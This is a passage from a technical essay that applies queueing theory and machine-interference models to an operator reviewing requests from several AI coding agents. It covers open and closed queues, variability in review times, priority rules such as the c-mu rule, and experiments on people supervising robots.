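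Factories usually faced the opposite balance, with expensive machines and cheaper labour. *The Economic Assignment of Men to Machines* (Nagachandran, 1976) works through a case in which a machine runs 20 times as long as it takes to fix, and an hour of machine waiting costs five times as much as an hour of the operator's time. The saturation point is 21 machines, but the number recommended in its charts is only 8. By the recursion, an operator with 8 machines would be busy 37% of the time. LINDO's *Machine Repair Model*, an example for optimization software, instead keeps the number of machines at ten and varies the number of repairers. A stopped machine costs $350 an hour and a repairer $30. Machines run for 5 hours on average and take 1 hour to repair. The cheapest crew is four people, each busy 42% of the time.

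Low utilization can thus be the right choice if waiting does enough harm. An operator whose agents handle urgent incidents is in a similar position to these factories. If the agents are working through a backlog that nobody is waiting for, it makes sense to run enough of them to exceed the saturation point.

### If requests keep coming

In an open queue, waits have no upper limit. Suppose requests arrive at random at a constant average rate, and that they would keep the operator busy for a share U of the time. The same balance of flows applies, except that arrivals no longer slow down as the queue grows. The chance of finding n + 1 requests with the operator is then always U times the chance of finding n. The average number works out at U / (1 − U), and a new request has to wait for all of them:

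W = S × U / (1 − U).

Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general version with an extra factor for the variability of review times, which equals 1 for exponential times.

For one-minute reviews, the wait is 4 minutes at 80% utilization, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. At 100% there is no stable average, and the queue grows for as long as the requests keep coming. The gap between the two kinds of queue is modest when the operator has time to spare and enormous when the operator does not:

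| Utilization | Mean wait, agents that stop | Mean wait, open queue |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 1.3 minutes (8 agents) | 2.5 minutes |
| 83% | 2.0 minutes (10 agents) | 5.0 minutes |
| 98% | 5.3 minutes (15 agents) | 49 minutes |
| 99.9% | 10 minutes (20 agents) | 27 hours |

Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter, in *Open Versus Closed*, found the same pattern on real web servers and in simulations. At equal load, the open system could take ten or more times as long to respond as the closed one. A closed queue slowly comes to resemble an open one as the number of sources grows. Response times became comparable at about 500 sources when service times varied only a little, but 1,000 sources were not enough when service times varied a lot. An open-queue formula can therefore overstate waits even with several hundred agents if the operator is very busy.

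Code review in a software team is often close to an open queue. Developers submit their changes as pull requests, which stay open until a colleague has reviewed them. Begeman (2026), in *The optimal number of unreviewed PRs is not zero*, considers a team that can review ten a day and used to receive seven. Utilization was 70%, so the average number of open pull requests was 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.3. With AI tools, the developers now submit 36% more, or 9.5 a day, and the average rises about eightfold, to 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The average time a pull request stays open rises from a third of a day to two days. Another 3% increase in submissions, to 9.8 a day, would bring the average number open to 49.

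These figures come from the formula, not from a real team's records, and they assume that developers keep submitting changes no matter how many are already waiting. Suppose instead that ten developers each take 1.2 days to write a change and then wait for its review before starting another. They produce 7.0 pull requests a day, with an average of 1.6 open. If AI makes them 36% faster, cutting the time per change to 0.88 days, they produce 8.4 a day, with an average of 2.6 open. The queue stays short, but the developers spend more of their time waiting, so the team gets only 20% more work done.

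### Which model fits

The closed model fits agents that stop until the operator responds, and the open model fits agents that start new work while their earlier work waits. When an agent finishes a task, the operator can choose whether it stops or starts new work.

If the same eight agents start new work without waiting for the operator to answer, each makes a request every 9 minutes, for a total of 53.3 an hour. The operator handles all of them, a quarter more than the 42.7 an hour from agents that stop and wait. The mean wait rises from 1.3 minutes to 8, but an operator who cares mostly about output may find the extra work done worth the longer wait.

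Ten agents make 66.7 requests an hour and the operator can handle only 60, so the backlog grows by 6.7 an hour and reaches about 53 by the end of an eight-hour day. The closed queue had a gradual limit on the number of agents, but here the limit is sharp and falls at Z/S, which is nine agents in this example. The queue eventually settles only if there are fewer than nine.

Even the open queue can be too optimistic, because it assumes that waiting does not create more requests. Begeman describes how developers whose work is held up start another branch, which then needs a review too. The older changes become outdated as the code around them changes, and the reviewer may have to look at them twice. Brooker (2023), in *Open and Closed, Omission and Collapse*, demonstrates a similar effect in a simulated server at 80% load. The queue sometimes grew long but always drained. When Brooker had clients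 resend any request that took longer than 15 milliseconds, more than 15 times the server's 99th-percentile response time, the queue grew without limit. Software that opens a second session whenever the first seems stuck could make a human operator's queue grow in the same way.

Some systems fall between open and closed queues. For example, a company might start an agent for each bug report. Reports arrive no matter how long the queue is, but each agent makes several requests before it finishes, and stops to wait for the operator each time. Schroeder and colleagues call such a system partly open. In their simulations, which used highly variable service times, it behaved much like an open queue when each visitor made five requests or fewer, and more like a closed one at ten or more. By this rule of thumb, agents that make four requests per task are closer to the open queue. However many requests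 each agent makes, the backlog grows without limit if bug reports come in faster than the operator can deal with them.

NASA researchers also used an open queue to model one person supervising several vehicles, and a later section compares that model with what people did. With coding agents, the operator can usually decide whether the queue is open or closed by limiting how much unreviewed work can exist at once. Under Begeman's hard cap on open pull requests, nobody can add a new one until an old one is cleared, which makes the queue closed again. Brooker notes that almost all stable computer systems in production have such a limit, either on the number of requests in progress or on the rate at which new ones may arrive.

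## How much does variability in run times and review times matter?

The figures for ten agents assume exponential run and review times, which real agents and operators rarely match exactly. An operator might approve 19 commands in 30 seconds each and then spend ten and a half minutes reading a finished change. These 20 reviews average one minute, so the limits on throughput are the same as if every review took a minute. The waits differ, by an amount that depends on whether the queue is open or closed.

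The usual measure of spread is the squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance divided by the square of the mean. It is 0 when all the times are equal and 1 when they are exponentially distributed. For the 20 requests above it is 4.75, almost entirely because of the one long review. Rework, covered in a later section, is one source of such reviews. The developer with five coding agents had three two-minute stops and one 14-minute review per task, which gives 1.08, so the exponential assumption was reasonable there.

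### Waits in an open queue

If requests arrive at random moments at a constant average rate, the mean wait is

W = S × U / (1 − U) × (1 + C) / 2,

where C is the squared coefficient of variation of the review times. This is the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula. The first two factors, for review time and load, give the wait for exponential review times from the previous section. The third is the effect of variability. It is 1/2 for fixed review times and 1 for exponential ones.

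TU Eindhoven's lecture notes *The M/G/1 system* derive the formula by splitting a new request's wait into two parts. The request waits first for the rest of any review in progress, then for the reviews of all requests already in line. The operator is busy with probability U, so if R is the mean time left in a review in progress, the first part averages U × R. By Little's law, the second part averages U × W, where W is the mean wait. So W = U × R + U × W, which gives W = U × R / (1 − U).

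The second step is to find R. If every review takes a minute, a request that arrives during a review waits an average of half a minute for it to end. With the mixed requests, the long review takes up 10.5 of every 20 minutes of work, so a request that arrives while the operator is busy has a 52.5% chance of arriving during a long review. The average time left is 5.25 minutes for a long review and 15 seconds for a short one. The weighted average is 2.9 minutes, almost three times the mean review time. In general, R is S × (1 + C) / 2.

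At 80% utilization, U / (1 − U) is 4. For reviews that average one minute, the waits are:

| Review times | C | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 minute | 0 | 2 minutes |
| Exponential | 1 | 4 minutes |
| Nineteen of 30 seconds to one of 10.5 minutes | 4.75 | 11.5 minutes |

The operator does the same amount of work in all three cases. To bring the mean wait for the mixed requests down to 4 minutes, the operator would have to accept fewer of them and work at 58% utilization.

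The Pollaczek-Khinchine formula requires random arrivals. Kingman's approximation, named after the mathematician John Kingman, drops this requirement:

W ≈ S × U / (1 − U) × (A + C) / 2,

where A is the squared coefficient of variation of the times between requests. Random arrivals have A = 1, which gives the previous formula again. According to Technion's *Non-Parametric Models of a Service System*, lecture notes that also call it the Allen-Cunneen approximation, it becomes exact as utilization approaches 100%. It is less accurate below that. If requests came exactly 75 seconds apart and reviews were exponential with a mean of one minute, utilization would be 80% and the approximation would give a wait of 2 minutes. The exact answer is 1.7.

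Kingman also showed that at high load, the waits of requests that have to wait are close to exponentially distributed. With the mixed requests at 80% utilization, a fifth of requests go straight to the operator, but about one in ten waits more than half an hour.

### Why the spread of run times does not matter in a closed queue

In a closed queue, irregular run times often don't lengthen waits. If review times are exponential and the agents run independently of each other, run times affect throughput and the mean wait only through their mean. Kingman's formula suggests otherwise, because irregular run times make requests arrive less evenly.

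Suppose each agent makes nine runs of 2 minutes for every run of 72 minutes, in random order, so the mean run time is 9 minutes. In the model, ten such agents with one-minute reviews make 49.9 requests an hour, exactly as many as ten agents with exponential run times of the same mean or ten that always run for 9 minutes.

To see why, imagine again an operator with an endless supply of stopped agents. Because the review times are exponential, restarts come at random moments, on average one every S minutes, whatever the running agents do. The chance that an agent restarted t minutes ago is still running is the chance that a run lasts longer than t. Adding up these chances over all past restarts gives the average number of running agents, which is the mean run time divided by S, or Z/S. Longer runs keep some agents in the count for longer, but if the mean stays the same, shorter runs offset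 them. The count also still follows a Poisson distribution, because restarts come at random moments and each restarted agent is still running or not independently of the others.

The difficult part is to prove that cutting the count off at N leaves the rest of the distribution in the same proportions. In a 1985 paper, Sztrik did this by keeping track of how long each running agent had been running. The resulting equations have a solution in which only the mean run times affect how often k agents are running. Benson had shown this in 1957 for one operator and a particular family of run times, and Bunday and Scraton extended it to any distribution in 1980. Sztrik's version also allows each agent to have its own distribution and its own mean. (A later section looks at people who supervised vehicles of different types.)

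Telephone engineers rely on the same property when they use the Erlang B formula, which needs only the average length of a call. More generally, the property holds for any stage of a queueing network where nobody has to queue, provided the other stages meet certain conditions. Running is such a stage because agents never queue to run.

The recursion in the previous section is therefore more useful than its assumptions suggest, because the operator only has to estimate the agents' mean run time. But the mean is harder to estimate when run times are irregular. Ten agents complete about 400 runs in an eight-hour day. If run times are exponential, the average of 400 runs has a standard error of about half a minute. For the agents that alternate between 2 and 72 minutes, the standard error is about a minute, or 12% of the mean.

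### When review times are not exponential

The result for run times holds only if review times are exponential. In the earlier example with fixed 9-minute runs and fixed one-minute reviews, ten agents in perfect rotation produced 60 requests an hour. If the runs are exponential and the reviews still take exactly a minute, the agents produce 52.4. The run-time distribution matters here because fixed review times preserve any regularity in the runs, which exponential review times would soon disrupt.

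With exponential run times and any distribution of review times, utilization can still be calculated exactly. Let b(i) be the chance that none of i running agents stops during one review, which is the average of e^(−i × review time / Z) over all reviews. Let r(i) = (1 − b(i)) / b(i). The average number of reviews the operator completes between two idle periods is then

M = 1 + (N − 1) × r(1) + ... + r(1) × r(2) × ... × r(N − 1),

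where the term with n factors is multiplied by the number of ways to choose n agents out of N − 1. An idle period lasts Z/N on average, so

U = M × S / (M × S + Z / N).

With two agents, for example, M = 1 + r(1) = 1 / b(1). After each review the operator becomes idle unless the other agent stopped during it, so the average number of reviews in a row is 1 divided by the chance that the other agent did not stop.

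For ten agents that run for 9 minutes on average and need an average of one minute of review, the formula gives:

| Review times | Utilization | Requests an hour | Mean wait | Open-queue wait at the same utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 minute | 87% | 52.4 | 1.5 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Exponential | 83% | 49.9 | 2.0 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
| Nineteen of 30 seconds to one of 10.5 minutes | 77% | 46.1 | 3.0 minutes | 9.5 minutes |

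The mixed reviews reduce throughput by 12% compared with fixed ones and double the mean wait. For the developer with five agents, the spread hardly matters. If the two-minute stops and 14-minute reviews come in random order, utilization is 79.5% and the mean wait is 6.5 minutes, compared with 80.1% and 6.2 minutes for exponential times.

Long reviews do less damage in a closed queue than in an open one because each of the other nine agents can stop at most once during a 10.5-minute review. Maddah and El-Taha (2017), in *Analysis of a two-node closed queueing cyclic network with one non-exponential node*, call this effect self-correcting. They calculated it for one repairer with four machines, of which at most two ran at a time while the others served as spares. On average, a machine ran for 2.5 times as long as a repair took. The repairer was busy 73% of the time with fixed repair times,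 68% with exponential ones and 62% with a highly variable mixture. Raising the squared coefficient of variation of repair times from 25 to 500 only lowered the busy share from 58% to 56%, whereas in an open queue at constant load it would make the mean wait 19 times as long.

Schroeder and colleagues found a similar contrast in simulations at 90% load. More variable service times greatly lengthened response times in an open queue but had comparatively little effect in a closed one with ten sources. The effect in the closed queue grew with the number of sources, since more of them could get stuck behind a long job. Because the simulations kept the load constant, they did not show the loss of throughput in the table above.

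More variability sometimes even shortens the bottleneck's queue. *The Influence of Service-Time Variability* covers networks in which every stage has a single server and its own queue.

This 1986 paper reports that the mean queue at the bottleneck typically gets shorter as service there becomes more variable, because jobs pile up at the other stages. With one operator and agents that run freely, variability has the opposite effect. An average of 2.1 of the ten agents are stopped with fixed reviews and 3.1 with the mixed ones. The paper's result could apply if the agents also had to queue for something else, such as a shared test server.

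The mean and squared coefficient of variation are not always enough to describe review times in a closed queue. *Higher-order distributional properties in closed queueing networks*, by Brandwajn and Begin, compares two service-time distributions that share both values. In one, nearly all jobs took about 0.9 time units on average, but roughly one in 770 took some 76 units longer. In the other, almost nine in ten jobs took practically no time and the rest averaged 8.5 units. With ten jobs circulating, the probability that a job found the server free was close to zero for one distribution and almost 40% for the other. An operator whose review times are very uneven should therefore put the recorded times into the formula for b(i) instead of summarizing them first.

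Tests on machine interference found much smaller effects. Nagachandran simulated operators with fixed, normally distributed and Erlang service times (an Erlang time is the sum of several exponential stages), and none of the results differed significantly from those of Palm's exponential model. But none of these distributions is more variable than the exponential, and the choice of distribution would make little difference for a lightly loaded operator anyway. For eight machines that run 20 times as long as a repair takes, the exact formula gives an operator utilization of 37.7% with fixed repair times and 37.3% with exponential ones. The tests support the exponential model for routine repairs, but they provide little evidence about an operator who switches between quick approvals and long reviews.

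### Agents that start together

The spread of run times matters little as long as the agents stop independently, but agents wait much longer for review if they all stop at once. If an operator launches five agents at 9:00, and each runs for exactly 30 minutes and needs 6 minutes of review, they all stop at 9:30. The operator reviews them one after another and finishes the last at 10:00.

If the operator restarts each agent as soon as its review is over, the agents go back to work at 9:36, 9:42, 9:48, 9:54 and 10:00. They then stop six minutes apart, and the operator is free each time, so launching them together causes waiting only in the first round. After that, the operator completes five reviews every 36 minutes, or 8.3 an hour.

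If the operator instead holds every agent back until ten o'clock and relaunches them together, the same thing happens every hour. The operator completes 5 reviews an hour, which equals the lower limit N / (NS + Z), as it did for the ten agents restarted together in an earlier section. Relaunching together is considerably worse than random timing, since exponential run and review times with individual restarts would yield 7.2 reviews an hour.

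An operator might wait for all five agents to stop before starting the reviews, either to compare the results or to merge the changes before handing out new tasks. Irregular run times then greatly reduce throughput, because everyone waits for the slowest agent. If run times are exponential with a mean of 30 minutes, the last of the five agents stops after 68 minutes on average, so the operator completes 5 reviews per 98 minutes, or about 3 an hour. This is below the lower limit, which assumes that the operator is never idle while a request is waiting.

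Agents can also stop together by accident, for example when a service they all use fails. TU Eindhoven's notes give the extra wait in an open queue when requests arrive in groups. For groups of exactly five, it is 2 × S / (1 − U). With exponential one-minute reviews at 80% utilization, that adds 10 minutes to the 4-minute mean wait. *Injecting Realistic Burstiness to a Traditional Client-Server Benchmark*, by Mi, Casale and colleagues, notes that bursts are common in real workloads and harm the performance users experience, yet existing benchmarks had no way to include them.

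### An operator who checks every half hour

Many operators do other work and check their agents only occasionally. Queueing theorists study this as a server that takes vacations, or as polling, in which a server visits its queues in some order. The earliest polling study, in 1957, modelled a repairman tending machines in the British cotton industry.

If an agent is equally likely to stop at any moment between two half-hourly checks, it waits 15 minutes on average for the next one. Irregular checks lengthen the average wait. In Technion's notes on the same problem for bus passengers, the mean wait is half the average interval multiplied by 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the intervals. If the operator's checks are alternately 10 and 50 minutes apart, the average interval is still 30 minutes, but the mean wait is almost 22 minutes because most agents stop during the long gaps.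 If the intervals are exponentially distributed with the same average, the mean wait is 30 minutes.

In a closed queue, irregular absences do less harm if they take up little of the day. *The Impact of Disruption Characteristics on the Performance of a Server* (Sahba, Balcıoğlu and Banjevic) models a server that is away for an average of 2 time units after every 20 it is available. With 17 machines, an average of 14.3 were running when the absences were nearly equal in length, and 13.9 when they varied widely.

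Half-hourly checks disrupt the ten agents with 9-minute runs much more. If the operator deals only with the agents waiting at each check and then leaves, each agent can have at most two reviews an hour, so the ten can make at most 20 requests an hour. With exponential times they make about 19, compared with 50 if the operator responds at once. The mean wait rises from 2 minutes to about 22, which is more than half the time between checks because most agents stop soon after they restart and then wait for the next check. The operator could instead stay until no agent is waiting, but this takes 21 minutes on average if all ten are stopped at the start.

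Occasional checks reduce the request rate much less when runs are longer. Five agents that each run for two hours and need 5 minutes of review make about 2.4 requests an hour if the operator responds at once, and 2.1 if the operator checks every half hour.

With periodic checks, the exact length of a run also matters. An agent that always runs for 25 minutes and needs a one-minute review is ready at every half-hourly check. If its runs take 31 minutes, it misses every other check and gets one review an hour instead of two. Checking every 35 minutes would raise that to 1.7 reviews an hour.

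## Which waiting agent should the operator serve first?

If all the agents are alike and the operator can't tell how long a request will take, the order of service affects neither throughput nor the mean wait. Whichever agent the operator restarts, the same number of identical agents are then running, so they produce requests at the same rate. Lui's *Computer System Performance Evaluation* gives the matching result for open queues, where the order cannot change the mean wait if it ignores service times. Both results assume that the operator never sits idle while a request is waiting.

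The order affects how much waits vary. In an open queue at 80% utilization, with exponentially distributed review times averaging one minute, the mean wait is 4 minutes whether the operator takes the oldest or the newest request first. The standard deviation is 4.9 minutes with the oldest first and 13.6 with the newest first. An operator who always clicks on the latest notification will therefore leave a few agents waiting a very long time.

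### Shortest review first

The operator usually knows something about the requests. Suppose three agents are blocked and their reviews will take 2, 5 and 20 minutes. If the operator takes the shortest first, the agents wait 0, 2 and 7 minutes for their reviews to start, a total of 9. If the operator takes the longest first, they wait 0, 20 and 25 minutes, a total of 45. The operator works for 27 minutes either way.

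Doing the shortest review first minimizes the agents' total waiting time. Swapping two adjacent agents in the line doesn't change anyone else's wait, and whichever goes second has to wait for the other's review, so the total is smaller if the shorter review goes first. Any order other than shortest-first contains at least one adjacent pair that the operator could swap to reduce the total.

The same argument works when waiting is worse for some agents than for others. Let c be the loss from keeping an agent waiting for a minute. If agent A goes before agent B, B waits during A's review, and the loss is B's c times A's S. If B goes first, the loss is A's c times B's S. The loss is smaller when the agent with the higher c / S goes first. Queueing theorists write the service rate 1/S as μ, so they call this the c-mu rule.

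For example, one agent has a change that takes 20 minutes to review, and a customer is waiting for it, so each minute of delay costs $2. Another agent has a two-minute question about background work, where each minute of delay costs 10 cents. Dividing the delay cost per minute by the service time gives 2 / 20 = 0.10 for the change and 0.10 / 2 = 0.05 for the question, so the change goes first. The question then waits 20 minutes, which costs $2, whereas the opposite order would cost $4. In Technion's *Priority Queues* (2014), delaying one type of customer costs $3 a minute and serving them takes 6 seconds, while another type costs $5 a minute and takes 12 seconds. The $3 type goes first despite its lower delay cost because it takes half as long to serve.

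The swapping argument covers only requests already in line. New ones keep arriving, and the operator may regret having just started a long review. *The cμ rule revisited* (Buyukkoc, Varaiya and Walrand, 1985) showed that the rule is still optimal for any pattern of arrivals if the operator can interrupt a review and service times are geometric, the discrete-time counterpart of exponential times.

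### Two priority classes

An operator can get most of the benefit by sorting requests into two classes, such as quick approvals and long reviews, and taking the oldest request first within each class. For an open queue with random arrivals, extending the argument behind the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula gives the mean wait in each class (Technion).

Let U₁ be the share of the operator's time that the high-priority class takes up. A high-priority request first waits for any review in progress, which takes U × R on average, where R is the mean time left in such a review. It then waits for the high-priority requests ahead of it, which take U₁ × W₁. Hence

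W₁ = U × R / (1 − U₁).

A low-priority request waits for everything already ahead of it and also for high-priority requests that arrive while it waits. Its mean wait is

W₂ = U × R / ((1 − U₁) × (1 − U)).

In the previous section's example, the operator is at 80% utilization and gets 19 requests that take 30 seconds for every one that takes 10.5 minutes. The quick requests take up 38% of the operator's time and the long ones 42%, and U × R is 2.3 minutes.

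| Order | Quick requests wait | Long reviews wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 11.5 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Quick first | 3.7 minutes | 18.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Long first | 19.8 minutes | 4.0 minutes | 19.0 minutes |
| Quick first, interrupting long reviews | 9 seconds | 25.0 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

Putting quick requests first cuts the mean wait by more than half without the operator working any faster, but long reviews wait longer. Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved that if each request type's mean wait is multiplied by its share of the operator's time, the sum is the same for a wide range of service orders. In the first three rows of the table, that sum is 9.2 minutes. For every 20 requests, the 19 quick ones each wait 7.8 minutes less on average, and the long one waits 7.0 minutes more.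 Weighted by review time, the decrease and increase are equal, since 19 × 0.5 × 7.8 and 10.5 × 7.0 are both about 74.

Serving quick requests first lowers the mean wait because the mean counts every request equally and most requests are quick. If both classes take equally long to review, Virtamo points out in *Priority queues* that the average number of waiting requests is the same in any order. Ranking requests by urgency alone then moves waiting from urgent agents to others without reducing the total.

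### When the order changes the work

Kleinrock's law requires that the order of service not affect when requests arrive. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Queue with priorities* includes this condition in its definition of a work-conserving discipline. The condition fails in a closed queue, because the order of service determines when each agent can make its next request.

In a closed queue, a good order also gets more work done. If the operator reviews the three agents that needed 2, 5 and 20 minutes in that order, they restart after 2, 7 and 27 minutes. By the time the operator has finished all three reviews, the first two agents have run for 25 and 20 minutes, or 45 minutes in total, provided that neither has stopped again. With the longest review first, the agents restart after 20, 25 and 27 minutes, and by then they have run for only 9 minutes in total.

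Argon, Deng and Kulkarni (2016), in *Optimal control of a single server in a finite-population queueing network*, studied which request to serve first when the agents are identical but their requests vary randomly in kind. With two kinds, an operator who never interrupts a review gets the highest throughput by taking the quicker kind first. Agents that restart sooner also stop again sooner, so the operator is idle less often. The proof requires that the longer a review takes, the more likely it is to be of the slower kind, which is a stronger condition than a difference in mean review times.

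Argon and colleagues computed the best policy in 1,000 cases with three kinds of request and exponentially distributed review times. In every case, the best policy was to serve the kind with the shortest mean review time first. In another 90 cases, where one kind of request had two steps, shortest-first was optimal in 69 and its throughput was never more than 0.013% below the best. That small gap is weak evidence for shortest-first, because the operator was busy over 90% of the time in nearly all of the 90 cases, so no order could have changed throughput much.

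The gain is larger when the operator would otherwise be idle some of the time. One example is the developer with five coding agents, a run time of 20 minutes and one long review for every three quick ones. We assume that both kinds of review have exponentially distributed times, with means of 14 minutes for long reviews and 2 minutes for quick ones, and that they come in random order.

| Order | Requests an hour | Quick requests wait | Long reviews wait |
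|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 9.1 | 8.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |
| Quick first, interrupting long reviews | 9.8 | 0.5 minutes | 21.0 minutes |

With exponentially distributed times, no order can beat the one in the second row, so reordering can raise the developer's throughput by at most 8%. The gain would be smaller if the developer finished each long review before turning to anything else. With many more agents, the gain would almost disappear, because the developer would be busy nearly all the time in any order.

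Argon and colleagues also considered reviews with several steps, such as reading a change, testing it and merging it. If every request goes through the same steps, the operator should take one agent through all of them before starting on another. Suppose two changes each take 5 minutes to read and 5 to merge. If the operator finishes one change before starting the other, the agents restart after 10 and 20 minutes, compared with 15 and 20 if the operator reads both before merging either.

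### Agents that always differ

The results above assume that any agent may make any kind of request. But an operator may assign some agents small fixes that are always quick to review and others work that always needs careful reading. The order in which the operator serves them then determines which agents get to do more of their work.

*Nonpreemptive Scheduling of a Finite-Source Queue with Two Customer Classes* (Hirayama, 1987) builds on a 1982 finding by Hisao Kameda. If run times and review times are exponential and all N agents have the same mean run time Z, the average length of the operator's busy periods doesn't depend on the order of service. Idle periods last Z/N on average in any order, so the order doesn't change the operator's utilization, but it can change which requests fill the operator's working time. Hirayama proved that with two types of agents, the best policy is a fixed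 ranking by the value of a request divided by its mean review time. This is the c-mu rule with the value of finished work in place of the cost of waiting.

As an example, suppose ten agents run for 9 minutes on average. Five of them need half a minute of review and the other five need 2 minutes. The operator is idle for a share 1/G of the time, where G is the sum of

(i + j)! × C(5, i) × C(5, j) × (0.5/9)^i × (2/9)^j

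over all i and j from 0 to 5, and C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i agents out of 5. G comes to 9.0, so utilization is 89%.

If the operator interrupts any other work to serve one group, that group never waits for the other. The recursion for five agents then gives that group's share of the operator's time, and the other group gets the rest of the 89%.

| Priority | Quick agents' requests an hour | Slow agents' requests an hour | Total |
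|---|---|---|---|
| Quick agents | 31 | 19 | 50 |
| Slow agents | 16 | 23 | 39 |

The operator is equally busy in both rows but completes 30% more requests in the first. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the requests are worth. If a two-minute review produces four times as much value as a half-minute one, the two orders are equally good, and if it produces more, the slow agents should go first. An operator who counts requests instead of their value will tend to favor agents that do small jobs.

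### Agents with different run times

If the only aim is to keep the operator busy, the operator should serve the agent with the shortest mean run time, interrupting other reviews if necessary, because that agent will return soonest with another request. Courcoubetis and Varaiya proved this in *Serving process with least thinking time maximizes resource utilization* (1984). In *The maximization of CP-utilization in an exponential CP-terminal system* (1984), van der Wal found that the best fixed ranking does not depend on how long the reviews take.

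But utilization is a poor goal for a person. Under this rule, an agent that stops every 3 minutes with a 20-minute review goes ahead of one that runs for an hour and needs a one-minute answer. The rule makes sense when all reviews are equally long and equally valuable, because throughput is then proportional to utilization.

The answer is less simple when agents differ in run time, review time and cost of waiting. Iravani and Kolfal's *When does the cμ rule apply to finite-population queueing systems?* (2005) derives conditions under which the c-mu rule is still optimal if the operator may interrupt reviews. For operators who finish every review they start, Argon and colleagues describe a later result by Iravani and others that a fixed ranking is optimal, but that the best policy may never serve some types of agent. Even when no other agent is in line, one with a much higher waiting cost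 may need review before a long review ends. The risk of keeping it waiting can outweigh the benefit of starting a long review for an agent with a low waiting cost, and if the operator would never serve that agent, it isn't worth running in practice.

A ranking can also change with the state of the queue. In *Scheduling Policies for a Repair Shop Problem*, Liang, Balcıoğlu and Svaluto modeled several fleets of machines that share one repair shop and have spares in stock. A broken machine costs little while its fleet has a spare, but a lot once the spares run out. Their rule recalculates which repair would reduce costs fastest after each breakdown or completed repair. Its costs were close to the lowest possible, and it usually beat both first-come-first-served and a fixed ranking. Coding agents have no spares in this sense, but how much a stopped agent matters can similarly depend on the others.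 For instance, if three agents are trying different fixes for the same bug, delaying one hardly matters while the other two are running.

### Long reviews that never get their turn

Shortest-first can leave a long review waiting indefinitely, which computer scientists call starvation. This happens in an open queue if quick requests alone take up all of the operator's time. In a closed queue of identical agents, starvation is self-limiting because an agent waiting on a long review makes no quick requests. As long reviews accumulate, fewer quick requests arrive, and the operator gets to a long review sooner.

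Agents that always differ have no such protection. If the operator in the example had 20 quick agents instead of five and always served them first, they would take up 89% of the operator's time. The five slow agents would share at most three reviews an hour, so each would take at least an hour and a half to get through a round.

A common remedy is to raise a request's rank as it waits. The operator could, for example, divide the time each request has waited by its expected review time and serve the request with the highest result. A 20-minute review that has waited 30 minutes then ranks the same as a two-minute question that has waited three minutes. Short requests still tend to go first, but every request eventually reaches the top.

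Interrupting a long review makes quick requests wait even less, as the last row of the first table shows, but the formula assumes that the operator resumes exactly where they left off. With the mix in that table, about eight quick requests arrive in the course of every long review. If the operator needed a minute to find their place after each interruption, the extra work would push utilization past 100%, and the queue would grow without limit. (A later section covers the cost of switching between agents.)

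### Guessing the length of a review

The operator often can't know how long a review will take until it is under way, but a rough guess is enough. The figures for the two priority classes require only that the operator know whether a request is quick or long, and the headings in Claude Code's agent view already show roughly which it is.

Misclassifying some requests also does limited harm. In the example with a mean wait of 11.5 minutes, serving quick requests first gives a mean wait of 4.5 minutes when every request is classified correctly. If a fifth of the long reviews are mistaken for quick requests, the mean rises to 5.0 minutes. If half are, it rises to 6.2 minutes, which is still far better than taking the oldest first.

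### Software that ranks the requests

Roboticists have designed algorithms to make this choice for the operator. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021) considers robots that sometimes get stuck and need a person, but can also benefit from help earlier. Calculating the best assignment for the whole fleet quickly becomes impractical, because each added robot multiplies the number of possible situations. The calculation also has to be repeated whenever a robot or an operator joins or leaves.

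The paper treats the problem as a restless bandit, a model of many projects that keep changing whether or not anyone attends to them. The algorithm solves a small problem for each robot instead of one large problem. For each robot, it calculates the Whittle index, which is the hypothetical charge for the operator's time at which help would be just worth having. The index depends on the robot's current state, and the operators help the robots with the highest indices. In numerical experiments on two scenarios, this did better than a rule that considered only the immediate benefit. The c-mu rule also gives each agent a score that doesn't depend on the others.

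*Fleet-DAgger* (2022) concerns fleets of robots that learn from their human supervisors. This learning adds another reason to serve a request first. An answer that prevents ten similar questions saves the operator's time as well as the agent's, so the request may deserve a higher rank than the harm from delaying it suggests.

### Do people do better when told whom to serve?

All these rules assume that the operator can turn to any agent equally well. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this assumption in two experiments, reported in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*. Paid volunteers with no experience of controlling robots searched a simulated building for victims. Each robot followed its own route until it ran into trouble, and the volunteer then had to steer it to the next point on the route.

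The first experiment used six robots, and 30 people completed it. Each person worked for 15 minutes under each of three conditions: no alarms, a list of all the robots in trouble, or one alarm at a time with the oldest first. All failures were equally hard to fix, so the order should have made no difference. But people noticed failures sooner with the full list than without alarms, with total delays of 933 and 1,210 seconds. With single alarms the total was 1,120 seconds, not significantly better than without alarms. People also took longer to turn to a robot with a victim in view when they had single alarms than when they had the full list. They found about the same number of victims in all three conditions.

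In the second experiment, another 30 people each supervised eight robots that could fail in four ways. The researchers had timed ten other people repairing each kind of failure, so the software could now show the failure with the shortest expected repair first. The main task was searching for victims, and fixing robots was secondary.

| | Full list | Shortest repair first | Oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|
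| Failures fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Seconds from selecting robots to marking victims | 389 | 478 | 583 |

People fixed 8% more failures when they took the shortest first than when they took the oldest first. Theory predicts a difference in this direction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. People fixed just as many failures when they chose for themselves from the full list. However, they reported more frustration and missed the most victims under that arrangement, probably because choosing a robot took attention away from the search.

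When Chien, Lewis and colleagues first reported these results in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (2012), they concluded that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively. In the later paper, Lewis and colleagues emphasized instead that people who had to take the robot they were given did worse than the theory predicted. They suggest that a person who chooses the next robot has already begun to think about it, while a person who is sent to one has to work out where it is and what it was doing. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* likewise found that calculating where operators should look and telling them to look there is not enough.

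For coding agents, these results favor a sorted list over a screen that shows one request at a time. With a list, the operator can see which requests are quick and still handle two related ones together. This extrapolates from short sessions with beginners, who never had to judge anything as complicated as a code change.

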